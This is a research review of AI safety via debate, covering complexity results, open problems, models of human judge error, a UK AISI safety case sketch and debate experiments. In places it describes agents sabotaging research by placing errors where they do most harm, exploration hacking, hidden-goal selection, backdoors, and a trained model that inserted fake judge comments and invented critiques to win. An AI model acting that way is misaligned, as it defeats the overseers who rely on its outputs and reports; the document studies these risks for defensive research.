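In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. If ρ is constant, then for every Alice, is there a Bob who achieves the protocol's soundness guarantee with a circuit of size polynomial in q, n, d and 1/η? Or is there a family of aggregators for which every such Bob needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with q?

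The best upper bound, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in July 2026, is on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η².

The factor 2^q appears three times because the number of corrections to Bob's estimates can grow with 2^q, each correction changes up to 2^q probabilities, and Bob writes out the whole table of probabilities in each round. The lemma behind the construction already includes the work of computing the whole table, so a more careful count might remove the third factor.

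For simple aggregators, Bob may not need the table. Alice's rewards depend only on how likely each subclaim is to be true and how likely the aggregator is to output "yes". For 99 papers, this is 100 numbers instead of 2⁹⁹. Bob would have to keep these numbers consistent, meaning that some full table of probabilities produces them. For a majority vote, this is easy to check by sorting the subclaims. The same method of small corrections should then work with a number of steps proportional to q instead of 2^q.

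This is a sketch, and it wouldn't cover every aggregator. If the aggregator is an arbitrary logical formula, checking consistency has the same difficulty as Bob's linear program in Li and colleagues' protocol. For majority votes, however, that protocol has no exponential factor, so the overhead comes from how prover-estimator debate works, not from the problems it solves.

A complete answer would be either an efficient strategy for Bob with every aggregator that is easy to compute, or a proof that some of these aggregators force exponential growth even when ρ is constant. In this question, Bob may consult copies of Alice at every step, and her strategy is fixed before his.

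### How much must an opaque judge read?

The O(log n) bound on what a judge must read assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who know the judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what happens without these assumptions. Suppose the debaters run in polynomial time and can query the judge but not inspect its reasoning. How many bits, as a function of n, must the judge read for the honest side to win on every question of length n?

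Doubly-efficient debate already answers this for some tasks. Suppose a known program with T steps sometimes puts a question of l bits to a person, who always gives the same answer to the same question. If Alice's record stores each question in one piece, the judge reads Bob's pointer, one question and Alice's answer, or about

log₂ T + l

bits. For a million steps and questions of 2,000 bits, or 250 typed characters, this is about 2,020 bits.

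At the other extreme, the judge is a single opaque function of the whole debate. If any bit might change the verdict, nobody can work out the verdict without reading every bit, and cross-examination can't help because the judge has no known gates. So the answer depends mostly on the length of the longest question sent to the opaque part, and anyone modeling the judge has to choose how small that part can be.

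This still assumes that honest debaters can predict the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn how the judge decides. They know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. In each round, they get a new question, Alice states an answer, and they debate it. Afterward they learn the verdict but never the correct answer. The researchers count how often Alice's answer is wrong.

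For some sets of judges, competing debaters can't learn the correct answers at all, while cooperating debaters make only a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments to learn as much as possible about the judge. This is a problem for the usual argument for debate, which relies on competition to produce honesty. Lechner and colleagues characterize the lowest possible number of mistakes when the debaters cooperate without using randomness and the judge makes no errors.

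Each wrong verdict from the judge can lead to many mistakes. For any constant m > 1, there are cases where m mistakes are enough if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts force at least on the order of m × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k corrupted rounds lead to only about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

The original question is therefore partly answered, but no bound yet covers both the number of bits the judge reads in each debate and the number of debates that efficient debaters need to learn how the judge decides.

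### Can an unstable argument be made stable?

Suppose an efficient Alice can answer every subclaim in some tree, but some of the tree's splits are highly sensitive. Is there an efficient procedure that turns every such tree into another tree for the same claim, where Alice can still answer every subclaim and ρ^d is far below the number of final claims in the original tree?

Probabilistically checkable proofs do something similar for ordinary computations. They rewrite a proof so that if the claim is false, errors appear in a constant fraction of the places a judge might look. For example, suppose Alice answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a single wrong answer would ruin her argument. The judge picks a random subset of the questions and asks whether the number of "yes" answers in it is odd. If one of Alice's answers is wrong, her list gives the wrong result for half of all subsets. The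 chance that ten random subsets all miss the error is 1 in 1,024.

A typical subset contains 500 questions, so a person would have to make 500 judgments to check one count. Splitting the count into subclaims doesn't help, because changing any one answer changes whether the total is odd, so the sensitivity is as high as the number of subclaims. Checkable proofs for ordinary computations avoid needing so many checks by using the known rules for each step, but human judgment has no such rules.

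The ρ^d bound also limits how much any rewriting can help. An argument that needs a "yes" to each of the same 1,000 questions still takes about 1,000 queries, however Alice splits it. A successful rewriting would need new questions for people, with answers connected to the old ones.

Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to formalize their idea of asking several people each question. In an example with 1,000 questions, simple repetition makes their robustness condition harder to meet. With one person per question, one wrong answer in 1,000 (0.1%) changes the result. With nine people per question, five wrong answers to the same question are enough, which is about 0.06% of the 9,000 answers, so the judge would need almost twice as many spot checks. Repetition protects against people's random slips, but it doesn't spread the effect of one false step over the whole argument.

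Some claims have stable splits from the start. If a share of 1/2 + γ of many subclaims supports a majority claim, the sensitivity is about

1 + 1/(2γ).

This gives 4 when two thirds of the subclaims support the claim and 51 when 51% do. Nobody has characterized in general which claims have stable splits. It would be progress to prove a rewriting theorem for a natural class of claims, or to find a claim that efficient debaters can answer but that provably has no stable tree. The question assumes that everyone agrees on which final questions a person can answer.

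### The Alignment Project's list

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems from the Alignment Project, includes ten further problems about debate. The Alignment Project is a global fund of more than £15 million for research on AI alignment and control, and UK AISI hosts the list on its website. The debate problems refer to the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, so later work has already changed some of them.

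| Problem | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reduce the size of Bob's circuit, or prove that the bound is tight | Partly solved: Li and colleagues avoid the circuit with a different protocol |
| Bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without allowing obfuscated arguments | Open: Bob still only gives estimates or picks subclaims |
| Let Alice win with less accurate probability estimates | Partly solved: she needs none if Bob picks the subclaims, but she must still answer them correctly |
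| Prove that constructing Bob takes exponential time, and find the right definition of stability | Partly solved: the new definition has a matching lower bound, but the question about time is open |
| Show that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding accidental ones | Untouched by the 2026 protocols |
| Find theorems that turn unstable arguments in natural language into stable ones | Open: the 2025 result for independent evidence doesn't hold in its original form |
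| Limit how much more computing power Bob needs than Alice | Partly solved: Bob needs little for simple aggregators, but the number of debates still grows like ρ^d |
| Prevent debaters from withholding their best answers to influence training | Untouched by the 2026 protocols |
| Let Bob block questions that exploit systematic human bias | Open, and it depends on how one defines the bias |
| Find similar results for methods based on Bayesian reasoning | Untouched by the 2026 protocols |

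The problem about deliberate mistakes arises because, in most real arguments, a debater has to spell out what the question means before presenting evidence, and a mistake at this point can invalidate everything that follows. The prover-estimator theorems assume that everyone already knows such steps. The Alignment Project expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than strategic ones, so a guarantee against strategic mistakes might need less stability. Nobody has yet stated this precisely.

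Another group of problems concerns honesty instead of correctness. If debaters can't find the correct answer to a question, the current theorems don't limit what they may answer. Under one proposed definition, a debater is honest if no small circuit that can consult the debaters is much better than chance at telling correct runs from incorrect ones. This means the debaters have no unused knowledge that would reveal their mistakes. The open question is whether a theorem about honesty in this sense could hold with less stability and less computation.

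Another question on the list is for which problems a single untrusted prover can give guarantees. Chen, Kalai and Xi, whose work the project supported, answer this for robust computations and low-degree oracles. Barbara and colleagues proved that no efficient protocol covers every computation with an oracle.

One open question that goes beyond debate is how to stop an AI system from choosing among equally good solutions in a way that serves a hidden goal. A useful restriction on its choice would have to apply to the content of a solution and not its wording. For example, accepting only solutions whose text has a particular hash value would rule out most texts, but the system could still pick the solution it wants and reword it until the hash matches. With a ten-bit hash, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

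One problem close to ordinary complexity theory concerns backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input. The problem is to find a natural class of functions that developers can efficiently defend against backdoors but that no algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Another goal of the project is to develop machine-checkable versions of heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without strictly proving it. Such arguments could help estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests.

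## How the human judge is modeled, and what is disputed

Researchers have modeled the judge of a debate in four ways. From least to most realistic, the judge is a known polynomial-time algorithm, an oracle that is always right, an oracle that makes independent random errors, or a person who makes systematic errors that a debater can seek out. The main theorems hold for the first two models and, with some overhead, for the third. Only a partial proposal from 2025 addresses the fourth.

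### Which theorems survive

| Judge | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithm | Debate settles all of PSPACE; cross-examining the judge's own computation takes O(log n) bits; one prover is enough for PSPACE | Nothing, but nobody can write a person down as an algorithm |
| Oracle that is always right | Debate for PSPACE; doubly-efficient debate with one human judgment; prover-estimator debate; the protocol of Li and colleagues; one prover for robust computations | One prover for every computation; cross-examination of the human judgment itself |
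| Oracle with independent random errors | Doubly-efficient debate under the Lipschitz condition; the other protocols if several people answer each question | Any guarantee that relies on a single person's answer |
| Person with systematic errors | Debate still finds the conclusion that people's answers lead to | The guarantee that this conclusion is true |

Systematic errors in human judgment don't make any theorem false, because the theory counts as correct whatever answer people would give. If everybody wrongly believes that a study is flawed, debate will efficiently reward the debater who says it is, even though that debater is wrong.

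In most of these models, an algorithm runs the debate and people answer only a few questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a person the larger role of deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Acceptance depends on several checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Ten such checks are much better than one only if a false claim that passes one is still likely to fail another.

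### Why repetition cures only independent errors

Suppose that five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and a thousand judges would do no better.

Most groups are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of questions, including 2% where everyone shares the same misconception, and the judges' other errors are independent. A majority of five judges is then wrong about 2.5% of the time. Adding more judges can bring this close to 2% but never below it.

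This matters for the protocol of Li and colleagues, where an honest Alice has to survive every run. In the example with 268 runs, a single judge with a 10% error rate would almost certainly reject her at some point. With five independent judges per final claim, she survives all the runs about 10% of the time, and with 15 judges about 99% of the time. If people share a misconception about 10% of the final claims, extra judges don't help, and Alice can survive only by predicting the misconception and agreeing with it.

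Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce such systematic errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect these errors to be common in alignment research, where many tasks have no clear criteria for success. They argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work. They think debate may not prevent this because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a flaw.

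### Irving's proposal for systematic errors

A low error rate on ordinary questions may be a poor predictor of how often people err in a debate, because Alice writes the questions. Suppose people share a wrong belief about one question in 1,000. If Alice can think of 5,000 unrelated questions to rest her case on, there is a 99% chance that people are wrong about at least one.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for UK AISI, Irving proposes to assume only that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. He then adds a rule to the debate that lets Bob choose a set of questions, up to a share ε of all questions, on which he rejects human judgment. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob decides the answer.

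For example, suppose Alice's claim needs support from a majority of 60 studies, 40 studies support it, and each study takes one human judgment. If ε is 10%, Bob can reverse six judgments, which leaves 34 supporting studies, so Alice still wins. If only 35 studies had supported her, he could have reduced that to 29 and won. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the judgments are wrong.

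The result depends on what "all questions" means. Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally get and the questions trained debaters ask. People might be wrong about only 1% of normal questions, yet wrong about every question in a debate, because a dishonest Alice steers toward that 1%. Bob's rule protects against this by letting him reject the entire 1%, but it also lets him reject honest evidence. Questions about caffeine trials make up far less than 1% of normal questions, so Bob could reject every judgment in the caffeine review, and even an honest Alice would have no way to win.

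Counting only the questions in the debate avoids this problem, as in the example with 60 studies. But it requires assuming that people are rarely wrong even about questions that a dishonest debater may have picked because people get them wrong. This assumption is plausible if the range of questions is broad, but the protocol is then nearly useless on specialized topics. Narrowing the range makes the protocol more useful on those topics but the assumption less plausible.

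There is also a practical problem. A list of all the questions on which Bob rejects human judgment would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, which he calls Cliff, and using it like this:

1. The judge draws random questions and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. Whenever a question would go to a person, the judge first asks a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject the person's answer. If Cliff says yes, Bob sets the answer.

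Cliff starts from the same saved state each time, so Bob can't change Cliff's standards during the debate. However, Cliff would have to work out where people are unreliable before knowing what Alice will argue. Irving considered building up Cliff's standards step by step during the debate, but didn't know how, because the same questions can come up in different branches of an argument.

In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer to compare people's answers with. He also gave an extreme example in which the person is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do in general. If Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, Bob can reject every answer related to that program, because those answers are a tiny share of the answers about all programs.

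Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. When larger teams with more expertise and time can give better answers to a question, developers can compare ordinary judgments with those answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution still allows useful progress, so the true error rate might be higher than ε.

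Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a difficult task. Many of these mistakes are fairly random, whereas manipulation produces errors in a particular direction. A single number ε covers both kinds, although repetition can reduce only the random kind.

### Can people tell whether a split is valid?

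Even a judge who answers every small question correctly could be wrong about how the answers fit together. Li and colleagues assume that whenever the aggregator accepts a split, the subclaims settle the claim. Suppose Alice says that a drug is safe because no trial found serious side effects and every trial was well run. Both subclaims may be true even if the drug is harmful, for example because the trials lasted only a month. If the aggregator accepts this split, Bob has no false subclaim to pick, so Alice can win every run, however often the judge repeats the debate.

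People can probably often spot such gaps, because they have to look at only one claim and its subclaims instead of the whole argument. In some subjects, a computer can do the check. For example, a computation is correct if both its first and second halves are correct, so checking that split requires no human judgment.

However, a missing premise is easy to overlook, and Alice can look for splits with gaps that people tend to miss. One remedy would be to add "these subclaims settle the claim" as a further subclaim that Bob can pick. The number of runs would remain manageable. In the example with 66 of 99 supporting papers, the addition raises the fractional block sensitivity of each split from 3.9 to 4.9, and the average number of runs needed to catch Alice over three splits from 59 to 116. But a person would still have to recognize the gap once the debate reached it.

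Some true answers may also have no valid split, because they rest on experience with many examples. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, UK AISI considers this especially plausible in AI research, where a good sense of which projects are promising may be hard to defend step by step.

### Does a subclaim keep its meaning?

In the theorems, a question to the oracle is a string of text that has the same answer wherever it appears, but the meaning of ordinary words can change with context. Suppose Alice says a drug is effective because 66 of 99 studies found it effective. In 40 of those 66, "effective" means the drug lowered blood pressure, and in the other 26 it means patients had fewer heart attacks. All 66 subclaims are true, but neither effect was found in a majority of the studies.

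UK AISI lists this as a way for false claims to win in prover-estimator debate, because a person who judges only one final claim can't notice the inconsistency. Each run of Li and colleagues' protocol also ends with a single claim, so it has the same weakness. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, and UK AISI hopes future protocols will combine it with recursive debate.

The problem often doesn't arise for claims about software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large code change that narrows down to which version of a library the production system uses. A judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

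The rules could also require Alice to spell out her terms in every subclaim. In the drug example, she would have to write "the study found fewer heart attacks", which would quickly expose the trick. This works less well for terms such as "clear flaw", whose definitions would contain other words that need judgment. Longer definitions also give the person more to read, while debate is supposed to reduce the work to one small question.

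### Are arguments from human judgment stable?

An argument is stable if small chances of error in its subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability natural for imprecise human judgments. They expect a small ρ in empirical science and law, where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion.

Mathematical proofs are the main counterexample, but law has some too, because a prosecutor usually has to prove every element of a crime. An argument can also combine both types. Suppose a crime has four elements and, for each one, 66 of 99 pieces of evidence support the prosecution. The sensitivities multiply to

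4 × 3.9 ≈ 15.5,

so Bob needs about 16 runs on average to catch a false claim, although the argument has 396 final claims. A few necessary steps are therefore harmless. Debate stops saving work only if nearly every split requires all of its subclaims to be true.

Nobody knows how often real arguments are like this. UK AISI left the space for evidence of stability blank in its safety case sketch because it wasn't sure how to support the claim. The sketch also lists whether stability is a problem in practice as a question for experiments.

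Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability "only for usefulness, not safety", so unstable arguments lead to rejected answers instead of false ones. But if important questions mostly have unstable arguments, developers would have to do without the answers or get them from a system they can't supervise this way.

### A rational judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge who reasons correctly but can take in only a limited amount of evidence. Their model, feature debate, represents the world as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The correct answer to the debate question is a quantity that depends on some of these features.

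Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature each until both have made N arguments. They can't gain by lying about a feature, because the judge can check one feature. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly, except that the judge ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

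If the answer depends on at most N features, truth wins. An honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. With just one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three types of questions on which debate does badly:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose the answer is "yes" only if five features all equal exactly 1, as they do, and each debater has four arguments. The honest debater can reveal four of them. The opponent talks about other things, and the judge still considers it extremely unlikely that the fifth is exactly 1.
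- **Unstable debates.** Suppose that five features are each 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. All five happen to be 1. As the debaters reveal them, the judge's confidence in "odd" goes from 5% to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. If the debate ends early, the outcome depends on who spoke last.
- **Distracting evidence.** The dishonest debater reveals that a journal retracted the key study. The honest debater has to spend a turn revealing that the journal later reinstated it. With enough distractions like this, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the main evidence.

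Reversing the order of speaking can reveal errors in the judge's final estimate. If the estimate changes, the worst-case error is at least half the change. The test can't show that a debate works, because the judge can reach the same wrong conclusion in either order, as in the unfair example.

One special case where debate does better is when each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the answer is known. The effects of the evidence on the judge, measured in log-odds, then add up. Each debater presents the strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge can often stop early, too, because a debater's later arguments are no stronger than the earlier ones. If Bob is three points behind with five arguments left, and his last one was worth half a point, he can gain at most 2.5 points and can't catch up.

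In the other case, each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, and the features matter less and less. The first can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. After N rounds, the error is at most

L/2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 100 rounds, this is less than a thousandth of L, even though the debaters haven't fully revealed any feature.

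The negative results depend heavily on the rule that debaters may only reveal features. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, an opponent who denies that five features all equal 1 would have to name one that doesn't, and the judge could check it. Cross-examination also settles the odd-or-even question with very few bits. Kovařík and Carey themselves consider such commitments critical to the success of debate. The model also leaves out the possibility that a human judge might wonder why the opponent never mentions the five features.

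In other ways, a person could be worse than this judge. Kovařík and Carey mention judges who start with the wrong probabilities and debaters who use bribes or threats, but their theorems don't cover these cases. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

### The safety case sketch

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote the 2025 sketch for UK AISI to find out what else must be true for debate to make an AI system safe.

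Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one to two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the data center. The main danger in the example is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four claims:

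1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps training the agent through debate.
4. An agent with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim depends on good human input. Debate is meant to give nearly the same answers as a process that would build every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge decide each one. That process therefore has to produce true answers, so the people must not make too many systematic errors, and the model that simulates them must not add too many of its own. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training.

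Developers could compare people's judgments with known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answer. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases, but they might miss unknown ones. It is unclear what error rate would be low enough. The simulated judge might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in cooperation with the agent. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, although leaving out questions about values should remove some moral and emotional biases.

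Even with better judges, the first claim would still have a gap, because an agent might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reward, such as pointing out certain flaws in its opponent's arguments. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and has only early ideas for ruling it out.

### When a model can choose its errors

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them, or about ten, are bad. To sabotage the research, it has to get five particular actions wrong. If its errors fall at random and independently, the chance that all five are bad is 0.001⁵, or one in a quadrillion. If the agent can choose where its errors fall, it needs only five of the ten to sabotage the research.

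UK AISI therefore assumes that the agent places every remaining error where it would do the most harm. The fourth claim holds only if sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent is likely to get away with. The company resets the data center so that errors from different runs don't add up to sabotage. If a single bad action could be catastrophic, the third and fourth claims both fail.

The authors hope that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes would be more serious, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. That may be true of ordinary work, but an agent trying to do harm would search for exceptions.

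The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues' protocol would make it harder for the agent to hide a rare lie in the debate itself, but the agent could still look for questions that people get wrong.

The same problem affects the last check in the sketch. The company would use the agent's paper only if a version of the agent trained as a checker finds it true in all n debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false result, all three of three debates would miss it once in 1,000 cases. But a false result that depends on a mistake all the judges share could pass every debate, however large n is.

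## Experiments with human judges and language models

In most experiments on debate, the judge reads a whole exchange and picks the side that seems right. In the recursive protocols, a person answers only one small question at the end, and fixed rules determine the rest of the outcome. The AI company Anthropic chose the first format for its experiments in 2023, running each debate as a single transcript without a tree of subclaims. The aim was to make the process less brittle, although this could make some questions extremely resource-intensive or even impossible to resolve. Such experiments can measure how well people and models judge debates and how training affects the debaters. They provide almost no evidence about stability, which matters only when a claim is split into subclaims.

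### Debates about a hidden text

Early studies with language models mostly used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters had the story, but the judge saw only the quotes they selected. The studies usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) found that judges did better with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

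Consultancy could also be easy to beat. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training a better-calibrated judge, then training debaters on stories hidden from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the gain in judge accuracy at about 4%. It also describes a broader 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton. In that study, when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly.

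When a text is hidden from the judge, the debaters have more information than the judge does. In the theorems, they instead have more computing power, and the judge could look at anything but can't work through it all. Some of the newer studies are closer to the theorems' setting.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. Participants answered before and after the debate.

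Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (38 to 53 of 92 judges). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (41 to 39 of 80). Only the increase with debate was statistically significant.

The evidence from Carro and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that debate helps people and consultancy doesn't. There were only two possible answers, so judges who guessed at random after the debate would also have improved from 41% to about 50%. A score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be luck.

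Combining judges produced higher scores. With weighted votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This may be because people's errors stay more independent when they vote without talking.

Debate can help even judges with strong prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. With debate, these people judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly. Language models that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

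*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can change verdicts when the facts stay the same. In the experiment, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which two models accused different suspects using only facts from the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies.

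The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied it equally to accusations against the culprit and against an innocent suspect, so which side was right does not explain the shift. No type of rewriting had a significant effect on its own.

The debates covered only four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten versions that had swayed at least one of six language models. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training would also select for tricks that work, so the number may be realistic for a trained debater.

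In a recursive debate, rhetoric could affect only the last small question. But even a small effect would matter in the protocol of Li and colleagues, because an honest Alice has to survive every run.

### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested language models as judges of the same claims, with about 200 debates per model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. More worryingly, debate lowered the accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

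Elasky and colleagues tested judges on harder problems with nothing hidden from them. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Alice proposed a solution, Bob agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, Alice argued for her solution without Bob.

The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its scores for recognizing correct solutions and for recognizing incorrect ones. The percentages are the share of problems each model solves alone.

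| Task | Alice and Bob | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

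The first gain depends on the prompt and falls to 7.3 points with a simpler one. The two small differences are not significant.

A big gap in problem-solving ability is not enough for debate to help, since the second pair has a bigger gap than the first and gained nothing. Debate helped when Bob was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked Bob's objections instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

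Removing the second round of speeches also made no measurable difference. This is plausible when a single counterexample can settle whether a program works. The result doesn't show that deeper recursive debates are pointless, because nobody in this experiment split a claim into subclaims.

None of these tests covered collusion between the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a study of debates between models of many different strengths, also identifies this risk.

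### Training the debaters

Debate may help an untrained judge at first but stop helping once the debaters learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

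In the comparison condition, Alice submitted a solution and her reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. In debate, Bob wrote a critique before the judge voted, with a limit of between 50 and 150 words, and received a reward for every vote against her. The same model played Alice and Bob.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. These numbers come from three training runs without debate, four with it and one using the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is, because they treat several solutions to the same problem as independent.

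The more important result is that after the peak, accuracy declined without debate but stayed near its peak with it. Without debate, accuracy fell as Alice learned to fool the judge. She began to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words. Debate's stability is valuable because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall on tasks without known answers.

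Bob did not become honest, though. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and sometimes complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotes and errors. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the damage, but she also started using bold text, capital letters and accusations.

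When Alice is right, Bob has nothing to lose by lying, because he would lose the debate by being honest. Completeness requires that Alice can win even when Bob lies, so his lies are a problem only if the judge believes them. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, so completeness failed because of the judge. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens unless the rules restrict the players. The word limit prevented it, but it also keeps Bob from explaining subtle errors.

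Wells and colleagues reportedly found a similar pattern in concurrent work, where they also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. One debater, Alice, became more accurate, while the other, Bob, learned to win with spurious critiques.

One possible remedy is to train a second critic. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) as an example of large-scale training in mathematics that has already used a debate-like method, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. This suggests that such training is practical for proofs, but it doesn't test whether honest debaters win in front of a weak judge.

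### Does training reach the equilibrium?

A theorem about an equilibrium doesn't apply to debaters who never reach it. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the questions of whether theory could detect that training has stopped at a local optimum and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training ends in an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Both appear to be open.

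Some theory exists for idealized learners. The number of possible debate strategies is exponential, so no learner can try them all. In 2023, Chen, Chen, Foster and Hazan designed algorithms for finding the equilibrium of a game with this many strategies. Li and colleagues note that these algorithms keep both the learning and the judge's effort efficient.

The algorithms are designed to keep regret low. Regret is the difference between a player's average reward and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, if both players have low regret, the averages of the strategies they played form an approximate equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most one percentage point of win rate, neither can gain more than two points by switching away from its average strategy.

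Applying this to language models raises three difficulties:

- The algorithms rely on a subroutine that finds a very good reply to the opponent's play. Ordinary training would have to do this job, and it might miss the best reply.
- The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies used during training, while developers normally keep only the last version of a model. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can chase each other in circles forever even as their average play approaches the equilibrium.
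- The algorithms find the equilibrium of the game that the judge actually creates. If the judge prefers long critiques, the equilibrium strategy may be to write long critiques.

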